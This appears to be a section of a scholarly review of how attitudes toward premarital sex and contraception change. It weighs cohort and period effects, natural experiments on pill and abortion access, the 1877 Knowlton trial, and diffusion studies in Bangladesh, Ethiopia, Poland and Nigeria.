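### Why the causes stay partly tangled

In Smith's figures, among people aged 18 to 25 in the mid-1970s, the share who called premarital sex always wrong had risen by 5.2 percentage points eight years later. This could be an age effect, if marriage and parenthood make people stricter in any era, or a period effect, if everyone became stricter in the early 1980s. The figures fit both explanations because survey year and birth year together determine a person's age.

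Smith prefers the second explanation, partly because young adults in the early 1990s were also 6.1 points more disapproving than young adults in the 1970s. Ageing cannot explain that difference, since the two groups were the same age, but a cohort effect could. The newer generation may have been stricter from the start, and the older one may have become stricter with age. Because the survey data fit both explanations, Smith relies on other evidence, such as a study of some 40 attitudes, many unrelated to sex, which found the same conservative shift in the 1980s. This evidence makes a period effect more plausible but does not prove it.

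Later analyses also attribute most of the change after 1972 to differences between generations. Twenge, Sherman and Wells (2015), in *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972-2012*, used GSS answers from 33,380 adults. The share who thought premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 42% in the 1980s and 1990s, and to 58% in 2010–2012. Acceptance of sex outside marriage rose steadily from people born in 1901–1924 to the baby boomers, dipped slightly among those born in the late 1960s, and then rose to its highest level among those born after 1981.

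The data scientist Allen Downey extends the series to 2024 in *Sexual morality* (2026). The share who called premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. It was above 70% among people born in 1900 and is close to 10% among those born in the 2000s, a difference of roughly 0.6 points per birth year. The average birth year of adults moved forward by about 50 years, so generational replacement at that rate would lower opposition by about 30 points, slightly more than the actual fall of 27 points.

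Downey's period effect is much smaller, about 8 points from peak to trough. It raised opposition between 1980 and 2000, the years of the AIDS epidemic and the rise of the religious right. Downey notes the coincidence but does not test whether either caused the increase.

Downey's model estimates an effect for each birth year and each survey year but none for age, so any effect of ageing is included in the other two. If each extra year of age added 0.1 points to opposition, the model would overstate the difference between people born 50 years apart by 5 points and understate the liberalising effect of the period. Cohorts would still be the larger influence, but by less than the published estimates suggest.

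Opinion changed much faster when adults changed their minds than when younger generations replaced older ones. Disapproval of premarital sex fell by 5 points a year in Gallup's polls between 1969 and 1973. In the GSS, it fell by about half a point a year from 1972 to 2024, when most of the change came from generational turnover. Support for birth control information rose by about 1.3 points a year between 1959 and 1974. The questions were worded differently, but a tenfold difference in speed is too large for wording to explain. How fast a norm will change therefore depends mostly on whether adults will change their minds, and the direction of the generation gap doesn't show whether they will.

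### Do adults change their minds for good?

Repeated surveys interview new people each time, so they can show that a cohort's average moved but not who moved or whether they moved back. A panel interviews the same people again. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the GSS had put repeatedly to the same people between 2006 and 2014. They wrote the rival models of updating and settled dispositions as equations for person *i*'s answer *y* at time *t*:

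active updating: *y*(*i*, *t*) = *y*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *v*(*i*, *t*)

settled dispositions: *y*(*i*, *t*) = *U*(*i*) + *v*(*i*, *t*)

In both models, *v* is whatever is influencing the person at the time, such as a news story or a conversation. Under active updating, that influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. Under settled dispositions, the person returns to a fixed baseline *U*.

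Interviewing the same people three times can distinguish the models. Suppose a man says premarital sex is always wrong in the first interview and only sometimes wrong in the second. If he has changed his view, his third answer should be closer to the second than to the first. If his view is settled and he was just in a lenient mood for the second interview, his third answer is no more likely to resemble the second than the first. One man's answers prove nothing, but the pattern across thousands of people can show which model fits better.

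Kiley and Vaisey's results were mixed but better fitted the view that people's dispositions are settled. Most apparent changes were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

Adults' opinions are not always stable. Between 1959 and 1974, every cohort in Taylor and Smith's table became at least 12 points more favourable to birth control information. The shift was still there in 1977, so temporary moods cannot explain it. Birth control was a high-profile issue in those years, and adults may keep most of their opinions but revise one that the whole country is arguing about. A short panel from 2006 to 2014 could detect such a change only if a similar argument was under way at the time.

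*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the case for stable attitudes rests on panels that ran for only a few years, and that longer panels show attitudes changing after major life events. It uses six long-running panels to test a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but adults continue to adapt. Because marriage and parenthood tend to come at particular ages, this makes it harder to assume that ageing has no effect on sexual norms.

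### The fall in acceptance of birth control in 2026

Gallup first asked whether birth control was morally acceptable in 2012, when 89% of Americans said it was, according to Live Science's *Most Americans, Even Catholics, Say Birth Control Is Moral*. The figure stayed fairly steady for most of the following years and was 90% in 2025. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that it dropped to 83% in May 2026, the lowest on record.

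Chance alone is unlikely to explain a seven-point fall. For two independent random samples, the standard error of the difference between two shares is:

SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Gallup interviewed 1,024 adults in 2012. If it interviewed about 1,000 in both 2025 and 2026, the 95% margin of error for the change between those years is about 3 points either way. Real polls are less precise because pollsters weight the answers to match the population. For example, YouGov's *Birth Control* (2025) surveyed 1,136 adults and has a margin of 3.9 points, while the simple formula gives 2.9. Increasing the Gallup margin in the same proportion gives about 4 points, so the true fall was probably between 3 and 11 points.

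Cohort replacement cannot explain the change either. About 2% of the adult population turns over in a year, so replacement could lower acceptance by at most about two points, even if everyone who died had accepted birth control and every new adult rejected it. Either many people changed their answers in the same year, or the poll itself changed.

Birth control was one of five behaviours, out of 20, whose acceptance fell by between six and nine points. The others included gambling, having a baby outside marriage and cloning animals. An argument against contraception would probably not also turn people against cloning animals, so the five declines may have a common cause, such as a broader change of mood or a change in the kind of people who agreed to be interviewed.

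The breakdown by party doesn't help much. Acceptance of birth control fell by 11 points among independents, but the margin of error on that change is about 7 points if independents made up 40% of the sample. Acceptance of divorce moved oddly, falling by 14 points among independents and rising by 12 among Republicans. People can also change their party label between polls, so the independents of 2026 are not quite the same group as those of 2025.

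Gallup recorded a false alarm on a related question in 1987, when it found a rise in disapproval of premarital sex that Smith could not find in the GSS or other surveys. Gallup's own series showed no overall trend between 1985 and 1990. By contrast, the decline in support for birth control clinics between 1937 and 1947 appeared in successive polls. If the 2026 fall is a real change in opinion, Gallup should find acceptance still well below 90% in 2027 and 2028, and other pollsters should find a similar drop with the same question. Until then, the 83% is good evidence that people answered differently in May 2026, but weak evidence that the norm has begun to reverse.

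## Natural experiments: what changed when access changed

The pill spread through the United States in the same years as the women's movement, the Vietnam War, new laws against sex discrimination and, from 1970, legal abortion. Economists cannot isolate the pill's effects using national trends alone, so they have looked for laws or events that reached some groups earlier than others, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour they wanted to explain. They call such a study a natural experiment.

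### Consent laws and the Vietnam War

In most states in the late 1960s, an unmarried woman under 21 needed her parents' consent to get the pill. The Vietnam War made it a national issue that men could be drafted at 18 but could not vote until 21. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, and around the same time most states lowered the age of majority, at which a person can consent to medical care. Other states adopted a "mature minor" doctrine, which let minors consent to treatment they could understand. Goldin and Katz count nine states that let an 18-year-old get the pill without her parents' consent in 1969, and 30 in 1971. By 1974 almost every state did. A woman born in 1951 could get the pill on her own at 18 in Georgia but had to wait until 21 in Texas.

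The studies compare changes between states, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, 45% of women born in 1948 in one state married before 23, compared with 38% of those born in 1953, who could get the pill at 18. In a second state, where neither group could, the share fell from 50% to 45%. The first state's fall of 7 points minus the second state's fall of 5 gives an estimated effect of 2 points. Goldin and Katz extended this to all states and many cohorts with an equation of this form:

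*M* = state effect + birth-year effect + *γP* + *πA* + controls for race + error

*M* is 1 if a woman married before 23 and 0 otherwise. *P* is 1 if her state let minors get the pill when she was 18, and *A* is 1 if abortion was legal there at that time. The state effect removes permanent differences between states, and the birth-year effect removes changes that affected all states equally. *γ* is the estimated effect of access to the pill after these adjustments.

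The method fails if the states that changed their laws early were already heading in a different direction. In *More Power to the Pill*, Bailey (2006) checked whether any of 24 state characteristics in 1960, from women's age at marriage to washing machine ownership, predicted when a state gave young women access. Only the share of Catholics did, and more Catholic states changed later. Chance would produce about one such result in 24 tests, though Catholic lobbying could also explain it. The test is reassuring but not conclusive, because 50 states and the District of Columbia are too few to reveal moderate relationships.

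The laws affected who took the pill. In a 1971 survey that Goldin and Katz analysed, never-married women aged 17 to 19 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have taken it if their state let 16-year-olds get it without parental consent. Only 10.6% of the group overall had taken it, so this was a large relative difference. The difference was largest among college students, probably because university health services followed the law carefully. In 1966 only 3.6% of the colleges that answered a survey would prescribe the pill to unmarried students. By 1973 about 42% of undergraduates attended colleges that offered family planning regardless of age or marital status.

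### Marriage, careers and work

In Goldin and Katz's model, a couple delays marriage if the woman's career is worth more than what they lose by waiting, which includes going without sex. The pill reduces that loss. If the loss falls from 5 to 3, a woman whose career is worth 4 now does better to study first and marry later. As more people wait, those who marry late have more partners to choose from, so waiting also becomes more attractive to women who never take the pill.

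Goldin and Katz tested whether early access to the pill delayed marriage, using data on 60,714 college graduates in the 1980 census. Women were 2.0 percentage points less likely to marry before 23 if their home state let minors get the pill when they were 18. When Goldin and Katz instead measured access by age 17 and allowed each state its own trend, the effect was 3.2 points. The share marrying before 23 fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in 1950–1954, so they attribute between a quarter and just over a third of the fall to the consent laws.

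Their estimates for careers are more striking but less secure. The share of college-educated women aged 30 to 49 who worked as lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets rose by 1.7 percentage points between 1970 and 1990, and Goldin and Katz calculate that the pill can explain 1.2 to 1.6 points of this. But their calculation mostly compares successive birth cohorts nationwide, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that grew at the same pace. They argue that the laws against sex discrimination took effect slightly too late to have started the rise, and concede that feminism is the hardest rival explanation to assess.

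Bailey used the state comparison to study women's paid work, drawing on annual surveys from 1964 to 2001. At ages 26 to 30, women who had access to the pill before 21 were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force and worked at least 68 more hours a year. Among women who had given birth before 22, early access made no difference to work. Bailey took this as evidence that the pill increased work by delaying motherhood. She estimated that early access reduced the share of women who had a first child before 22 by 7 to 9 percentage points.

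That estimate was wrong. When other researchers asked for the code, Bailey could not reproduce the result, and explained why in *Erratum and Addendum* (2009). A mistake in the weights had given one small group of women 100 times its proper influence. The corrected fall in first births before 22 was only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

The correction did not affect the estimates for work, which came from a different survey, but it undermined the explanation for them. Even if every woman who postponed a birth had taken a job as a result, a fall of about one point in early births could not produce a four-point rise in work. IWPR, a research institute that studies women's economic position, suggests another explanation. A young woman who expects to control when she has children may invest more in her education and career, whether or not she would otherwise have become pregnant. This could also help explain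 why *The Opt-In Revolution?* (Bailey, Hershbein and Miller, 2012) found that early access raised women's hourly wages by 8% by age 50. But expectations are hard to observe, and the wage result depends on the same kind of state laws, whose dates were later disputed.

### Married women and the sales bans

For married women, the obstacle was older laws. By 1960, 24 states had laws against selling contraceptives, mostly from the late nineteenth century, and only seven of these states exempted doctors. In *Momma's Got the Pill*, Bailey (2009) used the differences in wording as a natural experiment, since legislators had written the laws before the pill existed. The wording also had little to do with how liberal a state was by the 1960s. For example, California had a sales ban, while New York had exempted doctors since 1873.

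Bailey compared married white women aged 18 to 39 in states with and without bans in the same region. By 1965, women in states with bans were 6 to 8 percentage points (25% to 30%) less likely to have ever taken the pill. That June, the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's law in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, and other states began to relax theirs. By 1967, the gap had disappeared.

Lower demand for birth control in those states probably doesn't explain the difference, because there was no similar gap for other contraceptives between 1955 and 1965. Couples could buy condoms by post or at petrol stations regardless of the law, but the pill required a doctor and a pharmacist, who could lose their licences. The evidence is weaker in the Northeast, where women interviewed in 1970 recalled little difference before 1965. Elsewhere, the rapid catch-up suggests that many women already wanted the pill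 before they could buy it.

### The pill or abortion?

Legal abortion arrived at almost the same time as the new consent laws. Several states legalised it around 1970, and the Supreme Court did so nationwide in 1973. Goldin and Katz controlled for whether abortion was legal, but not for whether an unmarried minor could have one without telling her parents. States often granted that right along with the right to the pill, so Goldin and Katz may have attributed some of the effects of abortion to the pill.

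*The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers, 2017) concludes that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution but that abortion allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood. The working-paper version, *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (Myers, 2012), distinguishes three legal situations for both the pill and abortion: not legally available, available to adults only, and available to minors on their own consent. The table shows, in percentage points, the estimated effects of legal abortion on what women had done before age 19, compared with women in states where abortion was illegal.

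| Event before age 19 | Abortion legal, minors could not consent | Abortion legal, minors could consent |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | −2.8 | −5.0 |
| First marriage | −4.1 | −5.5 |
| Marriage less than eight months before a first birth | −3.2 | −5.6 |

Without access to the pill or legal abortion, about 16% of women would have given birth before age 19, so a fall of 5 percentage points is a reduction of nearly a third. Legal abortion had about the same effect on all marriages as on "shotgun" marriages, which follow a pregnancy. This suggests that it delayed marriage mainly by letting women end pregnancies that would otherwise have led to a wedding. The corresponding effects of the pill were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

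Part of the disagreement with the earlier studies is about the dates of the laws. Four groups of researchers had coded when young women gained access to the pill, and their dates differed for 35 of the 51 jurisdictions. Three states show how far apart the dates could be.

| State | Access for women under 21, Goldin and Katz | Access for women under 21, Bailey |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1968 | 1972 |
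| Maryland | Between 1969 and 1971 | 1967 |
| Ohio | Between 1971 and 1974 | 1965 |

Some of these laws were ambiguous. Ohio had recognised mature minors since 1956, but Goldin and Katz were unsure whether this covered birth control. Bailey assumed that it did, once the Griswold ruling had removed the state's other restrictions. Myers checked statutes, court rulings, attorneys general's opinions and newspaper reports, and found different dates from Goldin and Katz for 27 states and from Bailey for 20. Myers judged most of the discrepancies to be errors rather than differences of interpretation.

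Using Goldin and Katz's data, Myers reproduced their 2.0-point effect on marriage, but changing only the laws' dates to the new ones reduced it to 0.01 points. The effect was also much smaller when Myers used the original dates with a different set of surveys. One possible reason is that the youngest women in the 1980 census were 22 or 23, so those with degrees had finished on time. The pill may have delayed marriage for women who graduated on time without much affecting graduates in general.

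Bailey and Melanie Guldi revised their dates in 2011, moving closer to Myers's, but still differed on 14 states. In eight of those states, women traditionally came of age earlier than men. Bailey and Guldi maintain that the lower age did not apply to medical consent, but Myers found no evidence for that. The dispute hardly affects the conclusion, since Myers got similar results with their revised dates.

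Bailey's 2009 correction, which predates Myers's papers, contains better evidence for the pill's effect. Women born before 1950 were at least 20 when the first states repealed their abortion bans, so legal abortion can hardly explain any delay in their first births before 21. Among these women, early access to the pill reduced the share who had given birth by 2 to 2.8 percentage points at each age from 18 to 22. The test is strong in principle, but it relies on twelve states that changed their laws early, and Goldin and Katz coded at least two of them, Maryland and Ohio, as states where women under 21 still lacked access in 1969.

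Myers also found that the pill had an effect where it was hard to travel to another state for an abortion. In 1971, 42% of legal abortions were performed on women from another state, so many women in states with bans had access in practice. Myers therefore repeated the analysis using only states that had legalised abortion early and states more than 500 miles from the main destinations. In these states, access to the pill reduced births before 19 by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for access to abortion. The pill probably delayed motherhood for some young women, but its effect on the average age at marriage is doubtful. Myers did not re-estimate the effects on careers and paid work.

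### More sex, and more births outside marriage

A contraceptive as reliable as the pill might be expected to reduce teenage births by more than this. Myers's explanation is that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each young woman who was having sex, but many more young women were having sex. The share of women who had had sex before 18 rose from 35% of those born in 1950 to 47% of those born in 1955. The share who had used family planning services by that age also rose 12 points, from 12% to 24%.

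A rough calculation shows how the two changes could cancel out.

| | Born in 1945 | Born in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Had had sex before 18 | 31% | 47% |
| Chance of pregnancy in the first year of sexual activity | 63% | 49% |
| Implied pregnancies among all women | 20% | 23% |

The last row is the product of the first two. Many women born in 1955 started taking the pill after the first time they had sex, so the 49% chance of pregnancy assumes that twice as many took it as reported using it that first time. Without that assumption, the chance of pregnancy would be 60% and the implied share of all women would be 28%. In either case, pregnancies rise even though contraception has improved.

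The claim that the pill helped change sexual behaviour has weaker support than the claim about abortion. The public version of the survey on sexual behaviour does not identify women's states, so Myers could compare only cohorts. Young women may have had more sex because they could get the pill, or sought the pill because they had already decided to have sex. The timing fits both explanations, and pill use and sexual activity could each have encouraged the other.

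Births outside marriage rose from about 5% of American births in 1960 to about 40% half a century later. In *The Paradox of the Pill*, Beauchamp and Pakaluk (2019) estimate that laws giving married women access to the pill raised the rate of non-marital births by 15% to 18%, about a third of the overall increase. Almost all of the effect was among minority women and women whose fathers had not finished high school.

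In the 2014 working paper, Beauchamp and Pakaluk show that unmarried women also benefited when seven states gave wives access to the pill by lifting their sales bans between 1961 and 1963. Among women interviewed after they had married, 24% in those states had used the pill before marriage by 1964, compared with 9% in states that still had bans. Non-marital births rose, mainly because fewer couples married after a birth. Ten years after the laws changed, women aged 19 to 25 who had a baby were 14 percentage points less likely to marry afterwards.

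Earlier theories had predicted something like this. Once most women could avoid pregnancy, a man might feel less obliged to marry a woman who became pregnant, including one who had been unable or unwilling to use the pill. In Goldin and Katz's model, women with poor career prospects also lose out, because they become less sought after as wives when other women's prospects improve.

These results need caution. Abortion law was also changing in 1971 to 1973, ten years after the early repeals. In the working paper, giving minors access to the pill lowered non-marital births, so the direction of the effect depended on which law changed. Beauchamp and Pakaluk also reported in the 2014 version that minors' access increased the number of women who completed college, but in the 2019 version they found no effect of the pill on education after high school. The finding on marriage is still relevant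 because it concerns a norm, the expectation that a couple will marry if the woman becomes pregnant. That expectation seems to have weakened over about a decade, while the gap in pill use between states closed in two years.

### The trial of 1877

Behaviour can also change quickly without a new device or easier legal access to an old one. In 1877 the British secularists Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant published a book by Charles Knowlton that defended couples' right to choose the size of their family and gave basic information on contraception. They wanted to be prosecuted so that they could test the censorship laws, and they were. Newspapers that had never mentioned contraception covered the trial at length, and sales of books and pamphlets on birth control surged.

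*Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) shows that the birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in 1877. The decline began at the same time in every region, in both towns and the countryside. Rising demand for education, a common economic explanation for smaller families, would have worked more gradually and affected some places before others. New contraceptives cannot explain the decline either, since most historians think methods changed little in this period.

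Other changes in Britain in the 1870s could also explain the fall in fertility there, so Beach and Hanlon compared people of British origin living elsewhere with neighbours of other origins. In Canada they compared English speakers with French speakers, in the United States the children of British immigrants with the children of other European immigrants, and in South Africa people of British origin with Afrikaners, who were mostly of Dutch descent. In all three countries, the fertility of the British-origin group fell relative to its neighbours' at about the same time as fertility fell in Britain. Before 1876, birth rates in Ontario and Nova Scotia were at least as high as in mainly French-speaking Quebec, but they then dropped well below Quebec's.

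Local wages, schools and laws cannot easily explain these gaps, because both groups lived with the same ones. For Canada, Beach and Hanlon also compared women of similar ages and occupations in the same county, which makes it less likely that differences in jobs explain the gap. The Catholic Church probably kept birth rates high in Quebec, but its influence there long predated 1877, so it does not explain why the gap opened then. It also could not explain the South African result, since most Afrikaners were Protestant.

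The dating is less exact outside Britain. The provincial figures for Canada are ten-year averages, so they place the break only between the decade before 1876 and the decade after it. Canada did not register births nationally, so Beach and Hanlon estimated them from the ages of children in later censuses. This method misses children who had died, but that would create a false break only if child mortality trends in the two groups had also begun to diverge around 1877.

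The simultaneous fall in fertility among British families on three continents is good evidence that something spread through cultural ties, but it does not prove that the trial was the cause. To test whether it was, Beach and Hanlon used an 1895 newspaper directory to compare British towns that gained a newspaper just before the trial with towns that gained one just after the coverage had died down. Fertility fell more in the first group, which had more exposure to the story. The effect was large enough for the trial to explain the break in the national fertility trend.

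This is the best evidence for the trial's influence, if the exact year a newspaper opened had nothing to do with local families' plans. But the trial took place in June 1877, so it could not have reduced births before about March 1878, and any fall during 1877 must have had another cause. The trial may have hastened a decline that was about to begin anyway. Beach and Hanlon suggest that it had such a large effect because many couples already had economic reasons to want fewer children.

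The speed contrasts with the slow spread of fertility decline from France, but the two findings are compatible if private willingness builds up slowly and a public event then prompts people to act on it. Couples who already wanted smaller families, but thought it shameful to limit births, could learn from a single news story that respectable people were defending the practice and that there were books on how to do it. The trial therefore spread information about birth control as well as making it seem more acceptable, and we can't tell from the birth records which mattered more.

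### Why behaviour is easier to measure than norms

The American studies have the same ambiguity. A new consent law makes the pill easier to get, but it may also reduce the stigma, since a doctor who can prescribe it legally may treat the request as more respectable. The studies estimate the combined effect on marriages, births and jobs. None of them includes survey data on what people in early and late states thought of unmarried women who took the pill, or what they believed their neighbours thought.

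State comparisons also can't detect norms that change everywhere at once. The birth-year effect in Goldin and Katz's equation removes any shift shared by all states, including one the pill may have caused through national magazines, television or a changed marriage market. If women in Texas became more willing to marry late because women in Georgia were doing so, the method would subtract that change from its estimate. The results could therefore understate the pill's total influence even if the estimate for each law were exactly right.

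Low use can also reflect a legal obstacle rather than disapproval. Support for access to birth control information was already widespread by early 1965, but pill use among wives in states with sales bans caught up with use elsewhere only after the Griswold ruling. Their lower use in 1965 probably reflected the caution of doctors and pharmacists rather than the wives' own opinions.

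## Village studies and formal models: why approval lags behind use

In rural Bangladesh, contraceptive use rose slowly even after free home delivery began. In 1978 the International Centre for Diarrhoeal Disease Research began sending health workers with free contraceptives to every household in 70 villages in Matlab every two weeks. Among married women aged 15 to 49 who were able to conceive, use rose from 40% in 1983 to 63% in 1993.

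In *Social norms and the fertility transition*, Munshi and Myaux (2006) describe the Bangladeshi family planning programme as quite possibly the most intensive ever, so lack of access can hardly explain why women were slow to use contraception. They argue that women were slow to find out what other women would accept. Economists studying premarital sex in the United States developed a different explanation, that parents pass on a stigma that outlasts the reason for it. Only this second explanation is about approval lagging behind use, since Munshi and Myaux were explaining why use lagged behind access.

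### Learning what others will accept

The traditional norm in Matlab was early marriage followed by continuous childbearing. Neither the Koran nor the Hindu scriptures take a firm position on contraception, but local religious leaders opposed it and linked it to promiscuity, even when married women used it. Villagers teased the health workers or refused to look at them, and one worker recalled people saying that a devil had come to destroy the women. Purdah, the seclusion of women, kept young wives of both religions close to home, so they seldom learned what other wives were doing.

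In Munshi and Myaux's model, each woman decides whether to use contraception and then meets another woman from her community at random. A user who meets a non-user suffers a penalty *l*, such as ridicule. A non-user who meets a user gains *g*, the standing that comes from censuring her. Some women, the conformists, never use contraception because of their religious convictions. The others, the reformists, gain *u* from using it. If a share *P* of the community uses contraception, a reformist can expect *u* − (1 − *P*)*l* from using it and *Pg* from not using it. Using it is better once *P* exceeds this threshold:

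*T* = (*l* − *u*)/(*l* − *g*)

Suppose *u* is 4, *l* is 6 and *g* is 2, which puts the threshold at 50%. Increasing the penalty *l* to 10 raises the threshold to 75%, while increasing the benefit *u* to 5 lowers it to 25% if *l* stays at 6. The community stays traditional if the share of reformists is below the threshold, and can settle into either pattern if it is above.

No one knows how many reformists there are, because everyone behaved the same way before the programme. In Munshi and Myaux's simulation, reformists make up 62.5% of women in some communities and 37.5% in others, and the threshold is 45%. Health workers persuade three-quarters of the reformists to use contraception in any given period, so early use is 47% in the first kind of community and 28% in the second.

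A woman initially thinks there is a 40% chance that she lives in the more reformist kind of village. She would have to be 90% sure of this to expect use above 45%. Each user she meets multiplies her odds by 5/3, so she would need to meet six in a row, and each non-user she meets lowers her odds. This is why change is slow even where most women would welcome it. In the simulation, change also requires health workers to persuade at least 72% of reformists at the start. Otherwise, early use would stay below 45% everywhere and no one would start unprompted.

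The model implies a rule for how women behave during the transition. If *x* is the share of women who used contraception in the previous period, then:

chance that a non-user starts = *k* × *x*

chance that a user continues = 1 − *j* × (1 − *x*)

Here *k* is the share of non-users who would start after meeting one user, and *j* is the share of users who would stop after meeting one non-user. A woman's choice therefore depends on her previous choice and on how common use was around her. Munshi and Myaux estimated both effects from records of every eligible woman at six-month intervals.

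### Influence or shared circumstances?

Neighbours' past use of contraception could predict a woman's own use even if they had no influence on her, because neighbours share a health worker and a local economy. Munshi and Myaux addressed this by comparing Hindus, who were 18% of the population, with Muslims in the same villages. The two groups shared a language and a health worker, but Hindu and Muslim women hardly ever talked to each other, because young wives went out mainly to visit kin and the two groups did not intermarry.

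The table shows how many percentage points a woman's chance of using contraception rose six months after use had risen by 10 points in her own group or in the other group.

| Women | Rise in own group's use | Rise in other group's use |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Hindus | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Younger than about 30 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Older than about 30 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Illiterate | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Literate | 1.3 | 0.8 |

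Contraceptive use among a village's Hindus was almost no help in predicting use among its Muslims. A better health worker or a run of bad harvests would probably have affected both groups alike, and Hindu use would then have helped to predict Muslim use even if the women never spoke. The results for age and literacy show that the method can detect influence between groups whose members do talk to each other.

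The effects look small because most women make the same choice as they did six months earlier. If use among Muslims rose by 10 percentage points and stayed there, the estimates imply that a Muslim woman's chance of using contraception would eventually rise by about 7 points. The rise is closer to 3 points in a version of the estimates that allows for permanent differences between women.

Circumstances could still explain the pattern if they changed for one religion at a time. Economic circumstances probably didn't, since villages where more Hindus farmed, fished or traded also tended to have more Muslims who did. The influence of religious leaders is harder to rule out. An imam who softened his position could have raised contraceptive use among Muslims alone, without the women learning anything from one another. The norm would still have changed, but because of the imam rather than the women.

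Women may have been learning about the contraceptives rather than the norm. Most users had injections, and some initially feared that these would leave them infertile. But when women stopped the injections and had babies, which should have reassured their neighbours, contraceptive use did not increase.

The claim that influence across religions was "entirely absent" is slightly too strong. Among women whose health worker belonged to the other religion, a 10-point rise in the other group's contraceptive use raised their own use by 0.5 points. This effect was clearly different from zero and about a third as large as that of an equal rise in their own group's use. Perhaps these health workers carried news between the groups.

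When Munshi and Myaux separated the most educated quarter of women from the rest, both groups responded more to contraceptive use among the less educated. This fits learning about a norm better than ordinary imitation, because educated women were more likely to use contraception anyway, so their use revealed less about what the village would tolerate.

The study did not measure approval, though the project's staff reported that opposition had weakened. The model assumes that private preferences and penalties never change, but a user still faces less disapproval as use spreads because she meets fewer non-users. Acceptance, in the sense of less disapproval encountered, therefore follows use without anyone changing their mind, and a survey of private opinions would not show it.

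### Friends in Ethiopia and Poland

Two studies that asked women to name their friends reached different conclusions about how much friends matter for contraceptive use. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* (Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues, 2011) covered 936 women in four villages, where modern contraceptive use was first recorded in 1995 and 18.8% of the women had tried it by 2008. Each woman named up to five close friends, and the researchers worked out which of them had used contraception before she did. Friends' earlier use added almost nothing to predictions of a woman's own use based on her age, schooling, number of children, religion, radio listening and village.

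They also found that 86% of the women who had used contraception had no friend who had used it before them. This is weak evidence against imitation, because chance would produce a similar figure when few women are users. If 5% of women have used contraception, the chance that three randomly chosen friends include no user is also 86%. The finding that friends' use did not improve the predictions is better evidence. Friends did seem to matter more to women who already had many children, so information may have helped those with a reason to act on it.

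Friends and relatives were the strongest predictor of contraceptive use in 22 rural Polish communities where 98% of people were practising Catholics. Colleran and Mace (2015), in *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, analysed interviews with 1,972 women there. They distinguished "artificial" methods, such as the pill, which the Church discourages, from natural ones, such as the calendar method. A woman with one friend who had used an artificial method had twice the odds of having used one herself, and a woman with two such friends had three times the odds. Doubling the odds would raise a 20% chance to 33%. Women whose sisters had used an artificial method also had higher odds, but women whose mothers had used one did not.

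The Polish data do not show who started using contraception first. Colleran and Mace say they cannot tell whether women copied their friends or became friends with women who had similar views. A single survey probably exaggerates friends' influence. In *The Examination of Diffusion Effects on Modern Contraceptive Use in Nigeria*, Guilkey, Escamilla and colleagues (2020) cite research in Ghana that followed people over time and found smaller effects, though they did not disappear.

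The stage of adoption may explain some of the disagreement. The Ethiopian villages had few users to copy, while 63% of the Polish women had used some form of contraception. The Ethiopian study gives stronger evidence about the order of events, but little about what happens once use is common.

Both studies found that religion mattered. In Ethiopia, Orthodox Christian women had about a fifth the odds of Muslim women of starting contraception in a given year, but they made up under 10% of the sample, and the two religions mixed in only one village. In Poland, women whose neighbours were more religious were less likely to have used artificial methods, which the Church discouraged, whatever their own religiosity. They were no less likely to have used contraception of some kind. This pattern suggests a norm, though reluctant local doctors or pharmacists could have had a similar effect.

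None of these studies asked women whether other people would approve. Guilkey and colleagues' 2015 Nigerian survey came closer, asking women whether they thought they would be praised for using modern contraception. It took place at the end of a four-year campaign to promote family planning.

| Area | Expected praise | Used modern contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Kaduna City | 35% | 21% |
| Other towns in Kaduna State | 49% | 10% |
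| Rural Kaduna State | 46% | 16% |
| Ibadan | 42% | 36% |
| Other towns in Oyo State | 54% | 31% |
| Rural Oyo State | 41% | 10% |

In all six areas, more women expected approval for using contraception than used it, the reverse of what a simple theory of lagging approval would predict. Some of the women who expected praise presumably wanted a child or had no partner, so use would stay below approval even without any stigma. The campaign may also have changed what women expected others to think before it changed what they did. Approval can come before use, at least where someone is promoting contraception.

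### Shame that outlasts its cause

A woman of 60 might go on condemning what her granddaughters do, and slow learning about other people does not explain why. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues offer an explanation in the 2014 version of their paper on premarital sex, whose draft reported the gap between practice and approval. In their model, parents instil shame in their daughters because a birth outside marriage would damage a daughter's earnings and marriage prospects. This takes time and effort, so parents do it only as far as it seems worthwhile.

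A daughter compares the pleasure of sex with its expected cost. She has sex if the pleasure is greater than:

*f* × (*S* − *R* + *A*)

*f* is the chance of pregnancy, *S* is the shame she would feel about a birth outside marriage, *R* is the relief from knowing that other girls are also having sex, and *A* is what she would lose in later life. Her parents choose the level of effort at which a little more would cost as much as it gained:

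*f*² × *d* × *S*′ × *D* = *V*′

On the left, *d* measures how many girls are close to indifferent, *S*′ is the shame added by a little more effort, and *D* is the parents' own loss if their daughter has a birth outside marriage. *V*′ is the burden of that extra effort. The chance of pregnancy is squared because better contraception both leaves parents with fewer pregnancies to prevent and makes shame a weaker deterrent, since the daughter is less likely to incur it. If the other terms stay the same, halving the chance of pregnancy cuts the return on shaming to a quarter.

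In an invented example without peer effects, girls' pleasure from sex is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the later loss is 5. Shame rises with the square root of parental effort, and each unit of effort is equally burdensome for parents. Parents then choose a level of shame equal to 10 × *f*².

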